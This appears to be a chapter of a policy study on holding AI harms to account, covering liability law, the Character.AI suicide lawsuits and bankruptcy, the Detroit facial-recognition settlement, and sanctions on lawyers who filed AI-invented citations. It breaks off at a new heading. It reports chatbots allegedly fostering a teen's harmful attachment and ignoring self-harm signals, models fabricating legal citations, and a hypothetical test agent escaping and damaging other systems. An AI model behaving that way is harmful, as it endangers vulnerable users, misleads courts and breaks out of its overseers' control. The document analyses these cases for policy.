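Bias in a CV screener is hard to detect because each rejection may seem reasonable on its own, and the bias appears only in the pattern across hundreds of applications. Rejected applicants seldom know to complain, so a regulator that relies on complaints will probably miss the problem. The software may also run on a supplier's computers in another country, and the supplier may have updated it since the decision in question. An inspector who tests it today would then be testing a different version.

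The AI Act's logging duty addresses part of this problem, because a regulator that can demand six months of logs from a randomly chosen employer doesn't have to wait for a complaint. But the logs may not include applicants' sex or ethnicity, which an inspector needs to compare groups.

Regulators could also create their own evidence by sending test applications, as researchers have long done to detect discrimination by landlords and employers. If a CV-screening system advances 40% of men and 30% of women with equivalent qualifications, an inspector needs roughly 350 invented CVs for each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant difference. Writing 700 plausible CVs by hand would take weeks, but a language model can do it in minutes, which makes this violation easier to detect. However, if the CVs differ only in the applicant's first name, the test will miss a system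 that ignores names but marks people down for years spent raising children.

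## Civil liability: making those responsible pay

Damages go to the person who was hurt, rather than to the state as a fine does. The prospect of paying them deters careless firms much as fines do, but no official has to inspect anything because the victims and their lawyers find the evidence and bring the case. In the United States, these lawyers often work for a share of the damages.

### Negligence and strict liability

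Under a rule of negligence, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. American courts often explain reasonable care with a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. A firm is negligent if it leaves out a precaution when

cost of the precaution < fall in the chance of harm × size of the loss

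Suppose a safeguard for a diagnostic program costs its provider €100,000 a year and removes a 1% yearly chance of a €20 million loss to patients. It prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × €20 million = €200,000 a year, which is twice its cost, so the provider should adopt it. If the provider doesn't and the loss occurs, a court that applies this test will make it pay the €20 million. If the safeguard cost €300,000 a year, the provider could leave it out and owe nothing, and the patients would bear the loss.

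Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Without the safeguard, it would expect to pay €200,000 a year in damages, so it would still buy the safeguard at €100,000 and refuse it at €300,000. In theory, both rules lead a well-informed firm to take the same precautions.

Negligence and strict liability differ in who bears the harm that remains after a firm has taken care, which affects how much of a risky activity firms undertake. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the incentives the two rules create. Suppose that even with the safeguard, the program causes €50,000 of expected harm a year, and the provider earns €30,000 a year from selling it. Under negligence, the provider keeps selling because a careful firm owes nothing for the remaining harm. Under strict liability, it stops, and society is €20,000 better off, provided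 that the program was worth no more to its customers and their patients than the price they paid.

In medicine, patients often gain much more from an AI system than its provider earns. Under strict liability, a program that saves ten patients and kills one could bankrupt its provider, which owes damages for the death but receives only a licence fee for saving the ten. A passage in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) makes this objection, arguing that courts cannot see enough of the good that AI systems do, so strict liability could discourage systems that are very beneficial on balance.

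But negligence is also hard for courts to apply, because a judge has to decide what a reasonable developer would have done in a field where good practice can change within months. Technical standards and audits can help by showing what careful firms do. Under strict liability, the court does not have to decide whether the developer acted reasonably, although the victim still has to prove that the product caused the injury and, in most product cases, that it was defective.

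### When the threat of a lawsuit is too weak

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better. Liability does worse when the regulator knows more about the risk than the firm does, when the firm could not pay for all the harm, and when victims are unlikely to sue. The fourth factor, administrative cost, usually favours liability, because courts get involved only after an injury, whereas a regulator has to supervise everyone.

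The second and third factors reduce what a firm expects to pay:

expected damages = chance of harm × damages the firm can pay × chance that victims sue and win

Here is what happens to the €100,000 safeguard.

| Situation | Expected damages it avoids | Does the firm buy it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The firm can pay in full, and victims always sue and win | €200,000 | Yes |
| The firm has only €5 million | €50,000 | No |
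| The firm can pay, but victims sue and win only 40% of the time | €80,000 | No |

For most AI systems, the provider knows more than any regulator because it has the test results, the training data and the records of use. This difference in knowledge favors liability over regulation. But a small clinic that buys a diagnostic program knows little about it, while a regulator that collects reports from 500 hospitals may notice a fault that no single hospital could. Governments also know things about biological weapons that they will not share with a software company.

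A more serious problem is that those responsible may be unable to pay. Many AI products come from start-ups with little money, and shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. Shavell calls this the "judgment-proof problem" in a survey of accident law. Large companies can also be unable to pay if the harm is big enough. A cyberattack that shut down a national power grid could cost more than most AI developers are worth.

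People harmed by AI systems are often unlikely to sue. Even if a rejected applicant finds out that software ranked her, a lawyer might cost more than the €5,000 in wages she lost. Group claims help victims share that cost. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let applicants over 40 join a collective claim that Workday's screening software had discriminated against them by age. Courts can also raise damages to account for victims who don't sue. If only 40% of victims sue and win, damages of two and a half times the loss would give companies the full incentive to prevent harm. American courts sometimes award such punitive damages, but most European courts don't.

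In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) shows that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally best for society. Regulators lack perfect information, and firms discount damages they may never pay. Both weaknesses are plain in AI, so legislators should have a good reason for giving up either liability or regulation.

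### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

Since 1985, people in the EU have been able to claim compensation for injuries from defective products without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It was unclear whether this applied to software. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product, whether it is installed on a device or runs on the provider's servers. Free open-source software developed outside any business is exempt. According to the law firm Covington (2025), victims can now also claim compensation for psychological harm and for property damage of any amount.

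Take a patient whose tumour a hospital's diagnostic program missed. She has to prove that the program was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect made her worse off. Under the old rules she would have had to do this largely without seeing the provider's records. The new directive gives her two kinds of help, which Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes as access to evidence and rebuttable presumptions. They work as follows:

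1. She presents enough facts to make her claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs, with protection for trade secrets.
3. If the provider refuses, the court presumes that the program was defective. It also does so if the program broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned.
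4. If the technology is so complex that she still faces excessive difficulty, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.
5. The provider can try to disprove whatever the court has presumed.

The third step connects liability with regulation, because a provider that breaks a safety duty in the AI Act becomes easier to sue. The EU's postponement of the Act's high-risk duties therefore weakened private claims as well as public enforcement, although other product safety laws still apply to medical devices. In most countries, a provider can still escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Providers of neural networks, whose failures often surprise their own developers, will probably use this defence often.

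The directive covers death, injury, damaged private property and lost private data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it does not help an applicant rejected by a biased CV screener. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the same limit to AI agents. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent loses a customer's money.

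#### A late start

Member states have to apply the directive from 9 December 2026, and many started late. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that about a third of the 27 had published draft bills. Probably even fewer had passed a law by then. The delay matters because an injured person can't sue a company under the directive itself, only under the national law that implements it. Until a state passes that law, its old one continues to apply.

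Even where governments act on time, the new rules will take years to reach most cases. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that the rules apply only to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The hospital's existing program stays under the old law unless someone substantially modifies it.

#### The proposal that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped people sue a careless deployer as well as a provider, and claim for losses that the product rules leave out, such as those from discrimination. It would also have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's harmful output.

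The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement between Parliament and the member states. Industry groups had argued that the new product rules and the AI Act made the proposal unnecessary. The Commission was also promising businesses fewer rules at the time, and critics saw the withdrawal as part of that shift.

Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left. The article reported that recent incidents with AI agents had intensified the debate, including over harm done during testing. The product directive doesn't help with such harm, since a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that it never put the product on the market. If a test agent escaped and damaged another company's systems, that company would have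 to sue under ordinary national law and prove fault.

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties that support the Commission's president disagreed in October 2026 over whether to bring back AI liability rules. Product liability law now covers software that injures people, and it already covered the example a Green member gave: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Supporters of a new law have a better example in the rejected job applicant, who has to prove fault or discrimination with little access to the evidence.

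### The Character.AI cases

Character.AI is an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or companions. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left Google to start the company in 2021 and have since returned to Google.

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who had confided in a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide in November 2023. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots, one of which played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. Other families later sued too, including Juliana's in September 2025.

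#### What the families claimed

In *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, Duffy reports Garcia's main allegations: that the company had no proper safeguards to stop her son from forming a relationship with a chatbot that drew him away from his family, and that the app did not respond adequately when he began to mention harming himself. Her legal claims were that the app was a defective product, that the company had been negligent, and that it had failed to warn parents of dangers it knew about.

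Garcia's claims against Google mattered because Google could pay. She alleged that the underlying model was invented at Google, and that Google helped build it into the app and supplied the computing power. She therefore argued that Google was liable as the manufacturer of a defective component.

#### Product or speech?

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gives users a right to receive what a chatbot writes. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but let most of the case go ahead, including the claims against Google. She was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage".

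For product liability, the judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in it. The order by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) did not decide whether Garcia's account was true, because at that point in a case the judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks only whether they would be enough to win.

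In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman calls the ruling extremely dangerous for the AI industry. He considers it obvious that words strung together are speech, and argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it says. He is right that design and speech are hard to separate in a chatbot, because its conversation is the product. But some of the alleged defects are clearly design defects. A court need not judge any idea the chatbot expressed to decide whether the company should have checked users' ages or shown a crisis line when someone mentioned suicide. Goldman also argued that the First Amendment rules out compulsory age checks online. A month after the ruling, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites, which weakens his objection.

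His more practical objection, about Google, is that if every company that supplies a model is liable for what others build with it, suppliers may stop letting outside developers use their models, which would strengthen the largest firms. But Garcia alleged that Google did much more than supply a model, and a company that only sells access to one could still argue that it played no part in designing the app.

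#### Changes for minors, and the settlements

After the lawsuits, Character.AI added pop-up messages that point users to mental health resources. In October 2025 it announced a system to check users' ages and said it would end open-ended conversations for under-18s by 25 November, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. Teenagers could still use the app to create stories and videos.

Lawsuits were probably one cause of these changes, but US senators had also questioned the company, the FTC had ordered it to explain how it protects children, and California had just passed a law on companion chatbots. Nobody has measured whether teenagers are safer as a result. Some may have moved to general chatbots, which nearly a third of American teenagers say they use every day.

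In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others from New York, Colorado and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, so other companies can't tell what the harm cost the defendants. The families avoided years of appeals, but no higher court will use these cases to decide whether a chatbot is a product.

#### The bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had between $50 million and $100 million in assets, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), and more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

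Character.AI listed potential legal liabilities among its reasons for filing for Chapter 11, but its running costs look like the larger reason. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing the chief executive's declaration, reports that computing cost $10 million a month in 2025, while revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The company would probably have been in financial trouble even if nobody had sued it.

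At an auction in December, an investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs won the app with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney won a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims for $20 million. A court must approve both sales and will hear the matter on 7 and 8 December. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows. If the court agrees, a family whose child was harmed in 2025 would generally have to claim against what is left of the old company, not the new owner. If, for example, $30 million remained for unsecured creditors and their claims totalled $120 million, each would receive a quarter of what they were owed.

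Bankruptcy also exposes users to a harm unrelated to the lawsuits, because the company can sell their conversations. Forty-two attorneys general moved to block Character.ai's bankruptcy sale. They say the data covers more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belong to minors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises that the buyer will not receive any under-18 accounts or their data.

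These events fit Shavell's second condition closely. A start-up that loses millions of dollars every month has little reason to fear a judgment it could never pay, and its investors may prefer fast growth to expensive safeguards. Garcia's claim against Google was a way around this problem, but few start-ups have a backer like Google.

### The Detroit settlement

A settlement can also require a defendant to change its conduct. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched a blurry security camera image with an old driving licence photograph of him. Williams, who had not been in the shop, spent about 30 hours in custody. The American Civil Liberties Union sued the city on his behalf in 2021.

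The city settled in June 2024. It paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to the following terms, which the court can enforce for four years:

- Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition result, or because a witness picked the person from a photo line-up that followed directly from one. They need independent evidence.
- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
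- The police must review every case since 2017 in which they used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The money alone would have done little, because Detroit's annual budget exceeds $2 billion and taxpayers, not the officers involved, paid the damages. The new rules, however, bind the police in every later case. The rule on line-ups addresses a real risk, because software that searches for similar faces finds people who look like the suspect, and a witness may then pick one of them in good faith. The review of old cases could help people who never sued, perhaps because they did not know that software had led the police to them.

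The settlement came more than four years after Williams's arrest. In the meantime, in February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after another false match. A rule against relying on such line-ups, adopted when Williams first complained, might well have prevented her arrest.

### Insurance

A firm can buy insurance against being sued. Victims then get compensation even if the firm has failed, which is why most countries require drivers to carry liability insurance. But an insured firm has less to lose from causing harm, and whether it still takes care depends on how well the insurer can observe its precautions.

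Suppose the provider of the diagnostic program insures itself against the €20 million loss. If the insurer can check whether the provider has adopted the €100,000 safeguard, it can reduce the premium by €200,000 when the safeguard is in place, and the provider will adopt it. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, and the provider saves €100,000 by not adopting the safeguard. A good insurer would therefore check its customers' safeguards, much as a public inspector does.

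Insurers lack the data on harm per use that they would need to perform this role well for AI, so some have withdrawn cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims over generative AI. A business that relies on a chatbot may then be uninsured without noticing, though the exclusions at least give it a reason to ask what could go wrong.

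The evidence that liability reduces harm is stronger for driving than for medicine. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) found that in American states from 1970 to 1998, traffic deaths rose when more drivers had insurance and when states adopted "no-fault" laws that limited drivers' liability. This suggests that the prospect of paying damages saves lives. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no association between a greater risk of being sued and better care. One likely reason is that malpractice insurers seldom base a doctor's premium on that doctor's own record. Liability for AI would probably have a similarly weak effect if insurers charged every hospital or software company the same premium.

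Legislators could require AI developers to carry insurance, as drivers do. This would work for ordinary injuries, but no single insurer could cover the largest conceivable disasters. For nuclear accidents, American law requires each operator to buy the insurance available on the market and spreads further losses among all reactor operators. Frontier developers could form a similar pool, which would give each of them a financial interest in its competitors' safety.

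### Late and uneven, but no forecast needed

Critics object that liability comes too late and helps too few people. Sewell Setzer died 21 months before Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors, and his mother waited nearly two years for a settlement. Compensation depends on whether victims find a lawyer, where they live and whether the defendant still has money. An American teenager's family may win a large sum, while a European who loses a job because of a biased score may not find it worth suing.

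Defenders reply that liability does not require anyone to foresee the harm. When Character.AI opened to the public in 2022, no legislature had written rules for companion chatbots, and the AI Act, adopted two years later, did not list them among its high-risk uses. But the law of negligence and defective products applied to the app from its first day, though it was unclear how. California enacted its law on companion chatbots only in October 2025, a year after Garcia sued.

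Legislators can also learn from lawsuits what to regulate. Garcia alleged in her complaint that Google employees had warned before 2022 that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words, and she testified to the US Senate in September 2025. Regulators learned from the first cases that teenagers would form such attachments. Had they known earlier, they could have required crisis messages and age checks from the start. Regulating after the first accident is tolerable only when that accident is small enough to learn from. If a harm killed thousands of people at once, as an AI-assisted biological attack could, damages would come too late to teach anyone much, and the developer could not pay them.

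## Professional discipline: lawyers and invented citations

A lawyer who misleads a court can lose the right to practise, which most lawyers would fear more than a fine or a damages claim. Lawyers are a good test of whether professional discipline reduces the harms of AI, because they had a duty to check what they file long before chatbots existed, professional bodies have offered them guidance and courses on AI since 2023, and judges usually punish violations in published decisions that anyone can count.

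### Why language models invent cases

Lawyers support an argument by citing earlier judgments, each with a name and a reference number. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) explains that a language model generates text by predicting what is likely to come next. It is not a database of judgments, and because citations have such a regular form, it can easily write a convincing one for a case that never existed. Developers also tend to score models on correct answers alone, which rewards guessing over admitting ignorance.

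*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) measured this tendency to guess. Models read passages from American judgments that cited an earlier case, and had to choose from a list what that case had decided. For 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, the list left out the right answer, so the correct choice was "none of these". Six generative language models still picked a wrong answer for 38% to 86% of those passages.

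Newer models do not always invent fewer cases. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight successive ChatGPT models draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share that was invented or carried the wrong case name fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.2% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At that rate, a brief with 20 citations has about a 74% chance of containing at least one false citation, or less if the errors cluster in a few briefs. Tools built for lawyers search real judgments before they answer, but Magesh and colleagues (2025, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026) found that they still gave false or misleading answers to between 17% and 33% of queries.

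A false citation reaches a judge when everyone who handles the document leaves the checking to somebody else. The High Court of Justice's *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) describes two English examples. In the first, a trainee barrister cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against a London council. The law centre that had hired her did not look them up, because it never checked barristers' citations. She denied using AI, but the court thought she had either used it or invented the cases deliberately. In the second, a client who was suing a bank for £89.4 million researched the law himself with AI tools, and his solicitor put the results before the court. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including a decision attributed to the judge who was reading them.

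### Old duties and new guidance

Existing rules covered both of these failures. English lawyers had to work competently, be honest with the court (the duty of candour) and answer for work that others did under their supervision. American lawyers have similar duties, and under a federal rule, whoever signs a document is responsible for its contents.

Professional bodies have since explained how these duties apply to AI. English regulators and the Bar Council, which represents barristers, published warnings between October 2023 and January 2024. In 2024 the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512, advice that is not binding by itself. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports that the opinion requires lawyers to know the risks of generative AI, verify its output and supervise how others use it. Vaquill, a legal data vendor, adds that the opinion requires managers to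 set clear policies but lets the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task.

The English judges were stricter. They held that lawyers must check AI research against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' free database of judgments. They said that guidance on its own was "insufficient" and told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to ensure their lawyers comply. In future cases, the court will ask whether those leaders did so.

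American judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI. Some ban AI-generated filings, while others only require disclosure. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules to require filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist. Lawyers already had that duty, so such a rule probably helps mainly by reminding them of it when they file.

### From a warning to suspension

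The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca*, which a New York federal judge decided in June 2023. Two lawyers in an injury claim against an airline had cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for copies, they supplied texts that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database maintained by the French lawyer Charlotin.

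Courts have since responded in very different ways:

- **Warning.** In July 2023 a Texas appeals court found non-existent cases in a filing and decided not to report the lawyer to the state bar. More recently, a federal appeals court in Chicago merely reminded a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", over the objection of a judge who wanted sanctions (UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes the case).
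- **Fine.** A judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course on AI in legal practice, as AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported in June 2026.
- **Referral.** In June 2025 the English court referred the trainee barrister and the solicitors responsible in both cases to their regulators.
- **Suspension.** In July 2026 a tribunal in Ontario suspended a lawyer for six months. She had relied on invented or irrelevant cases and then lied to the court about using ChatGPT, as Mach (2026), in *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer’s license*, reports.
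- **Indefinite suspension.** On 24 November 2026 Ohio's Supreme Court suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four invented cases and neglected other clients. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) recounts that when a federal court asked for the four cases, she sent 1,395 pages of other judgments. The court fined her $7,500 in October 2025, and by March 2026 she had paid none of it.

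English courts can also punish contempt with up to two years in prison, but only if the lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true.

Lawyers have received long suspensions mostly for lying. The Ontario tribunal had not published its reasons when Mach wrote, and a lawyer she interviewed warned against concluding that misuse of AI alone leads to a six-month suspension. In June 2026 a federal appeals court in California suspended an immigration lawyer for six months, partly for false statements about his use of AI, and the Board of Immigration Appeals extended the suspension to the immigration courts in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026). Vaquill quotes the appeals court as saying that "lesser sanctions may have been warranted" if the lawyers had owned up when they corrected their filing.

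Judges have good reason to reward confession, because it stops the damage early. But rewarding it also means that severe penalties deter lying much more than carelessness. By Vaquill's count, 587 American decisions in the database involved lawyers, and 158 of them recorded a fine or costs award, with a median of $3,000. That is little compared with the value of the hours a busy firm saves by never checking citations, especially if few false ones are discovered. Public embarrassment probably deters lawyers more. Charlotin told AFP that a lawyer's credibility ends up "in tatters", even though some of these lawyers still win their cases.

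### What the database counts

Charlotin's list includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually fake citations. The list has grown more than tenfold in 15 months.

| Date | Cases listed | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | 206 | MPR News (2025) |
| January 2026 | 719 | Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) |
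| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| 19 October 2026 | 2,203 | Demir |

The list grew by almost three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and by about five a day between May and October 2026. It had grown at least that fast earlier in 2026, so the rate of growth seems to have levelled off.

Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Of 1,345 incidents up to April 2026, 803 involved people representing themselves, 509 involved lawyers and 16 involved judges. The American figures for October show a similar split, with 885 self-represented people and 587 lawyers. A judge can fine people who represent themselves or dismiss their case, but they have no licence to lose. In the formula from the first section, professional discipline therefore covers only about 40% of recorded incidents.

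### Has discipline failed?

Vaquill counted 4 American decisions involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October. This increase could mean that punishment doesn't work. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison hoped that the publicity around *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) he called this hope naive. Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

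But like any count of AI incidents, this one also depends on use and detection:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with a false citation × share of those that a court notices and writes about

Suppose that lawyers made 100,000 AI-assisted filings in one year, that 1% contained a false citation, and that courts wrote about 20% of those. The database would gain 200 cases. Suppose that the next year lawyers made 300,000 such filings but were more careful, so only 0.5% contained a false citation, and that courts were more alert and wrote about 40% of those. The database would then gain 600 cases, three times as many, even though each filing was half as likely to contain a false citation.

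These numbers are hypothetical because nobody knows the real ones. AI use has surely grown, and judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for. The count shows that discipline has not stopped lawyers from citing invented cases, but it cannot show whether they do so less often per filing than they would have without discipline.

People who represent themselves offer a rough comparison, since professional discipline does not apply to them. Liu and colleagues report that self-represented people's share of the cases has risen every year. This could be because discipline made lawyers more careful or because people without lawyers took up chatbots faster.

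Researchers could settle much of this by checking every citation in a random sample of each year's court filings, including citations that nobody had challenged. This would remove the effect of better detection. An anonymous survey of how many filers use AI would then help separate growing use from growing carelessness. To test whether a particular rule works, researchers could compare Florida's filings before and after May 2026 with those in states that did not change their rules. If one filing in 500 contained a fake citation, they would need roughly 23,000 filings from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall by half in that rate.

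Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions Oliver Roberts's cheaper proposal that American courts report every AI-related sanction to a central office. This would make the count more complete but still leave out invented citations that nobody noticed.

Medicine has far fewer identifiable cases of over-reliance on AI than law does. An invented legal case can be exposed quickly, and the false citation stays in the court file under the lawyer's signature. A missed tumour may be discovered a year later, in a patient who might have died anyway. The medical record may not show what the software suggested or whether the doctor would have made the same mistake alone. A medical board would therefore struggle to discipline a doctor for relying too much on AI, and a low number of disciplinary cases would be poor evidence of how often doctors do so.

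### Let the court's computer check

Courts could check citations automatically when a document is filed, rather than relying on lawyers to do it. In the simplest version, software would look up each case in a database, and the court would ask the filer to explain any that were missing. This would also cover people without lawyers, who aren't subject to professional discipline, and it would catch fake citations before opponents spent money looking for them.

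Liu and colleagues tested AI systems on harder versions of the task, using 390 legal excerpts, many with planted errors. GPT-5 with search tools found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code, a software agent running on Opus 4.8, found 63% of the errors, and 76% of its flags were correct. False alarms would make up a larger share of the flags in real courts, where errors are rarer than in the test. Most of the systems found over 80% of the invented or misnamed cases, but all of them did badly on wrong page numbers.

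Poor access to judgments caused many of the false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of American judgments, failed to find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A court that rejected documents because of such flags would punish people for citing obscure but real cases. Canada has better access because one free database covers all its courts, with nearly complete records since 2001. American courts could fix much of the problem by publishing their own judgments in one place, which would also help people who can't afford a commercial subscription.

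A lookup cannot show whether a real case supports the argument. In 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. A second AI model can help with this. In Demir's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong answer in 18.4% of passages. When Demir accepted its answer only if a small model agreed, the rate fell to 9.4% and the cost rose by about 1%. However, the share of passages sent for unnecessary human review rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The test also involved choosing from a list, which is easier than judging a whole brief.

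Lawyers may come to treat a clean result as proof that a brief is sound, which is a form of automation bias, so the duty to read the cases would have to stay. But courts could start with the simple lookup now. If they kept the results, they would also learn how many filings contain invented cases, which Charlotin's database cannot show.

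## Incident reporting and learning from failures

Courts that kept the results of automatic citation checks would find errors that nobody had complained about. Most AI failures leave no such record, so institutions learn about them only if somebody reports them. Suppose a diagnostic program often misses tumours on images from one make of scanner. A radiologist notices a missed tumour and reports it, and an investigator traces the error to the scanner. That one report can protect patients in every hospital that uses the program, because the provider can then retrain it or the regulator can bar its use with that make of scanner.

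This process can fail at any step. The radiologist may never hear about the tumour because the patient went to another hospital. Her own hospital may not report it for fear of a lawsuit. Two hospitals may describe the same fault so differently that nobody connects their reports, and a regulator who does connect them may lack the staff or legal power to act.

Suppose that doctors notice half of the missed tumours, hospitals report a fifth of those, investigators find the cause in half of the reported cases, and 40% of those findings lead to a change. Each missed tumour then has a 2% chance of getting the program fixed (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02). If the fault causes *n* missed tumours and each has a chance *p* of leading to a fix, then

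chance of a fix = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 2%, the chance of a fix is 64% for a fault that causes 50 missed tumours, but only 10% for one that causes five. If hospitals reported 80% of the missed tumours they noticed, the chance for the rarer fault would rise to 34%. Common faults therefore tend to get fixed eventually even when reporting is poor, but rare ones need good reporting. The formula overstates these chances because it assumes that each report's chance of leading to a fix is independent of the others, and a regulator who ignored the first report about the scanner will probably ignore the second.

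### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

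The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a national system for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, took over collecting the reports. A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller describes what went wrong, and NASA's analysts may call back with questions. They then remove the names, return the identifying part of the form to the sender as proof of filing, warn the FAA about urgent hazards, and add many of the anonymous reports to a public database.

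Two rules protect people who report. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it still generally waives the penalty when the pilot filed a report within ten days, the violation was unintentional, and the pilot had no other violation in the past five years. The FAA gives up only a little deterrence in exchange for information, because the waiver does not cover deliberate violations.

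A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It cannot fine anyone or write rules, and federal law keeps its conclusions about the cause of a crash out of damages suits. Its investigators can therefore concentrate on how to prevent future crashes.

NASA has received more than two million confidential reports about aviation safety. By the FAA's figures, the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. New aircraft, better training and new rules all contributed to that fall, and nobody has isolated the effect of confidential reporting.

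AI companies could copy aviation's neutral collector and anonymous database more easily than its waiver of penalties. A pilot has strong reasons to report, because she has a licence to protect and may die in the next crash. A software engineer has neither reason, and the penalties for AI failures mostly fall on companies. Waiving a company's fine whenever it reports a failure could reward it for careless testing. The whistleblower channels in California and the EU protect employees who report their employer's violations, not those who report their own honest mistakes.

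### Crash reports for automated cars

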